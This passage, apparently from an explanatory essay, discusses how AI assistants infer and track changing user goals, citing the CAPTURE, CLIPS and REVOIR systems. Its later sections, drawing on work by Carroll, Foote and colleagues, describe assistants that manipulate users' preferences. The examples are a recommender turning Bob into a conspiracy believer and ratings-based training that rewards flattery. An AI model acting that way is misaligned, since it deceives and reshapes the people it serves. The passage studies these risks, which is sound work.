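CAPTURE shows the trade-off between these errors in an assistant's long-term memory. If a user who likes detailed explanations asks for short ones, they may have changed their mind, want brevity only in certain meetings, or be making a sarcastic remark about a long answer. CAPTURE can revise the old preference, limit it to some situations, hold the new one back until there is more evidence, or ask the user. In simulated histories, it adopted 83.5% of real changes and wrongly accepted 8.9% of statements that were only sarcasm, typos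 or weak hints. A memory that favoured recent statements, much as the latest-move heuristic favours recent moves, adopted 85.7% of the real changes but wrongly accepted 41.2% of the other statements.

CAPTURE learned from labelled examples and does not compute what a rational planner would say. Most studies of inverse planning with language keep the goal fixed, and most studies of changing requests test assistants that do no inverse planning. An obvious next experiment would be to test CLIPS or REVOIR, with and without a switch probability, on a user who changes their mind halfway through.

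### Can an assistant list the goals?

A travel assistant that has not listed "side trip" as a possible goal canngive it a probability, just as the earlier observer could not after leaving C off the list. Ma and colleagues tested listing and ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, GOOD's pairwise ranking found it every time. When the language model had to produce the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than answering directly. Listing the candidates was clearly the harder part, though these questions were not about people's goals.

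The user may not have a definite goal. Ma and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people construct preferences as they go along instead of looking up ones they already have. Their example is a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for 12 and then rules out dairy. A probability of 0.6 for Lisbon could mean that the assistant is unsure what the user has decided, or that the user has not decided. Asking the user which city they have chosen resolves the uncertainty only in the first case, and in the second it would be more useful to help them compare the cities.

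### Do people choose their words efficiently?

Inverse planning works for movement partly because going the wrong way takes effort. Someone who walks ten blocks towards a market probably wants something there. But asking about Porto takes a few seconds, so people do it out of curiosity, and asking about it is weak evidence that they want to go. An explicit statement such as "I'm going to Porto instead" is much stronger evidence because people usually mean such statements, and the effort of making them has little to do with it.

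CLIPS assumes that people mention the important parts of their plans and keep it short. This fits requests for keys and doors better than jokes, complaints or thinking aloud. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the language model's probabilities are often sensitive to typos and text length, which may have nothing to do with the user's goal. REVOIR therefore uses a language model to rate how well each possible intention fits the conversation. This avoids some of that sensitivity, but the rating is not the probability that a person with that intention would say those words.

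### When the assistant changes the goal

Unlike the aliens in the maze, who did not know that anyone was watching, a user reads what the assistant writes. A glowing description of Porto might therefore cause the switch that the assistant then detects. CLIPS does not count its own actions as evidence about the goal, but it assumes that they cannot change the goal.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose future wants can depend on what the assistant does now. An assistant that aims to satisfy such a person may do best by making them easier to satisfy. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want. The first loses 100 points but turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at 100. If every item is scored by what Bob wants at the time, the gains exceed the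 initial loss by the third theory.

Judging the assistant by the person's original wishes would give it no reason to change them, but can be just as bad. For example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there after he had come to hate it. Judging by the person's final wishes gives the assistant even more reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles judging by final wishes, because people rate an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery.

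The travel assistant faces the same choice. Suppose the user would value the trip to Lisbon at 8 and the trip to Porto at 6. After an enthusiastic description of Porto, they would value Lisbon at 7 and Porto at 9.

| Values used to judge the trip | Say nothing and book Lisbon | Praise Porto and book it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's values before the description | 8 | 6 |
| The user's values after it | 7 | 9 |

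Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. One permits only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. Suppose the user would go to Lisbon if the assistant did nothing. This rule then forbids the assistant from praising Porto, because the result is worse by the user's earlier values. It would also forbid an accurate description that produced the same numbers, even if the user was glad to have read it, because the numbers would be the same whether the assistant informed or manipulated the user. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence on Bob can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematics.

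For most requests, the assistant should act on the later goal. If a user planning a trip to Lisbon reads accurate information and decides on Porto instead, the earlier plan should not bind them. The earlier goal deserves more weight when the user deliberately tried to bind their later self. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Alice's current goal is easy to infer because she has just stated it, but whether the assistant should act on it depends on how much authority she meant to give her earlier instruction and whether the assistant's own replies have weakened her resolve.

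An assistant could try to estimate what the user would have wanted if the assistant had said nothing, but nobody can observe the same user both with and without the assistant's message. Even a neutral question such as "Do you want to go to Porto instead of Lisbon?" may suggest an option that the user had not considered.
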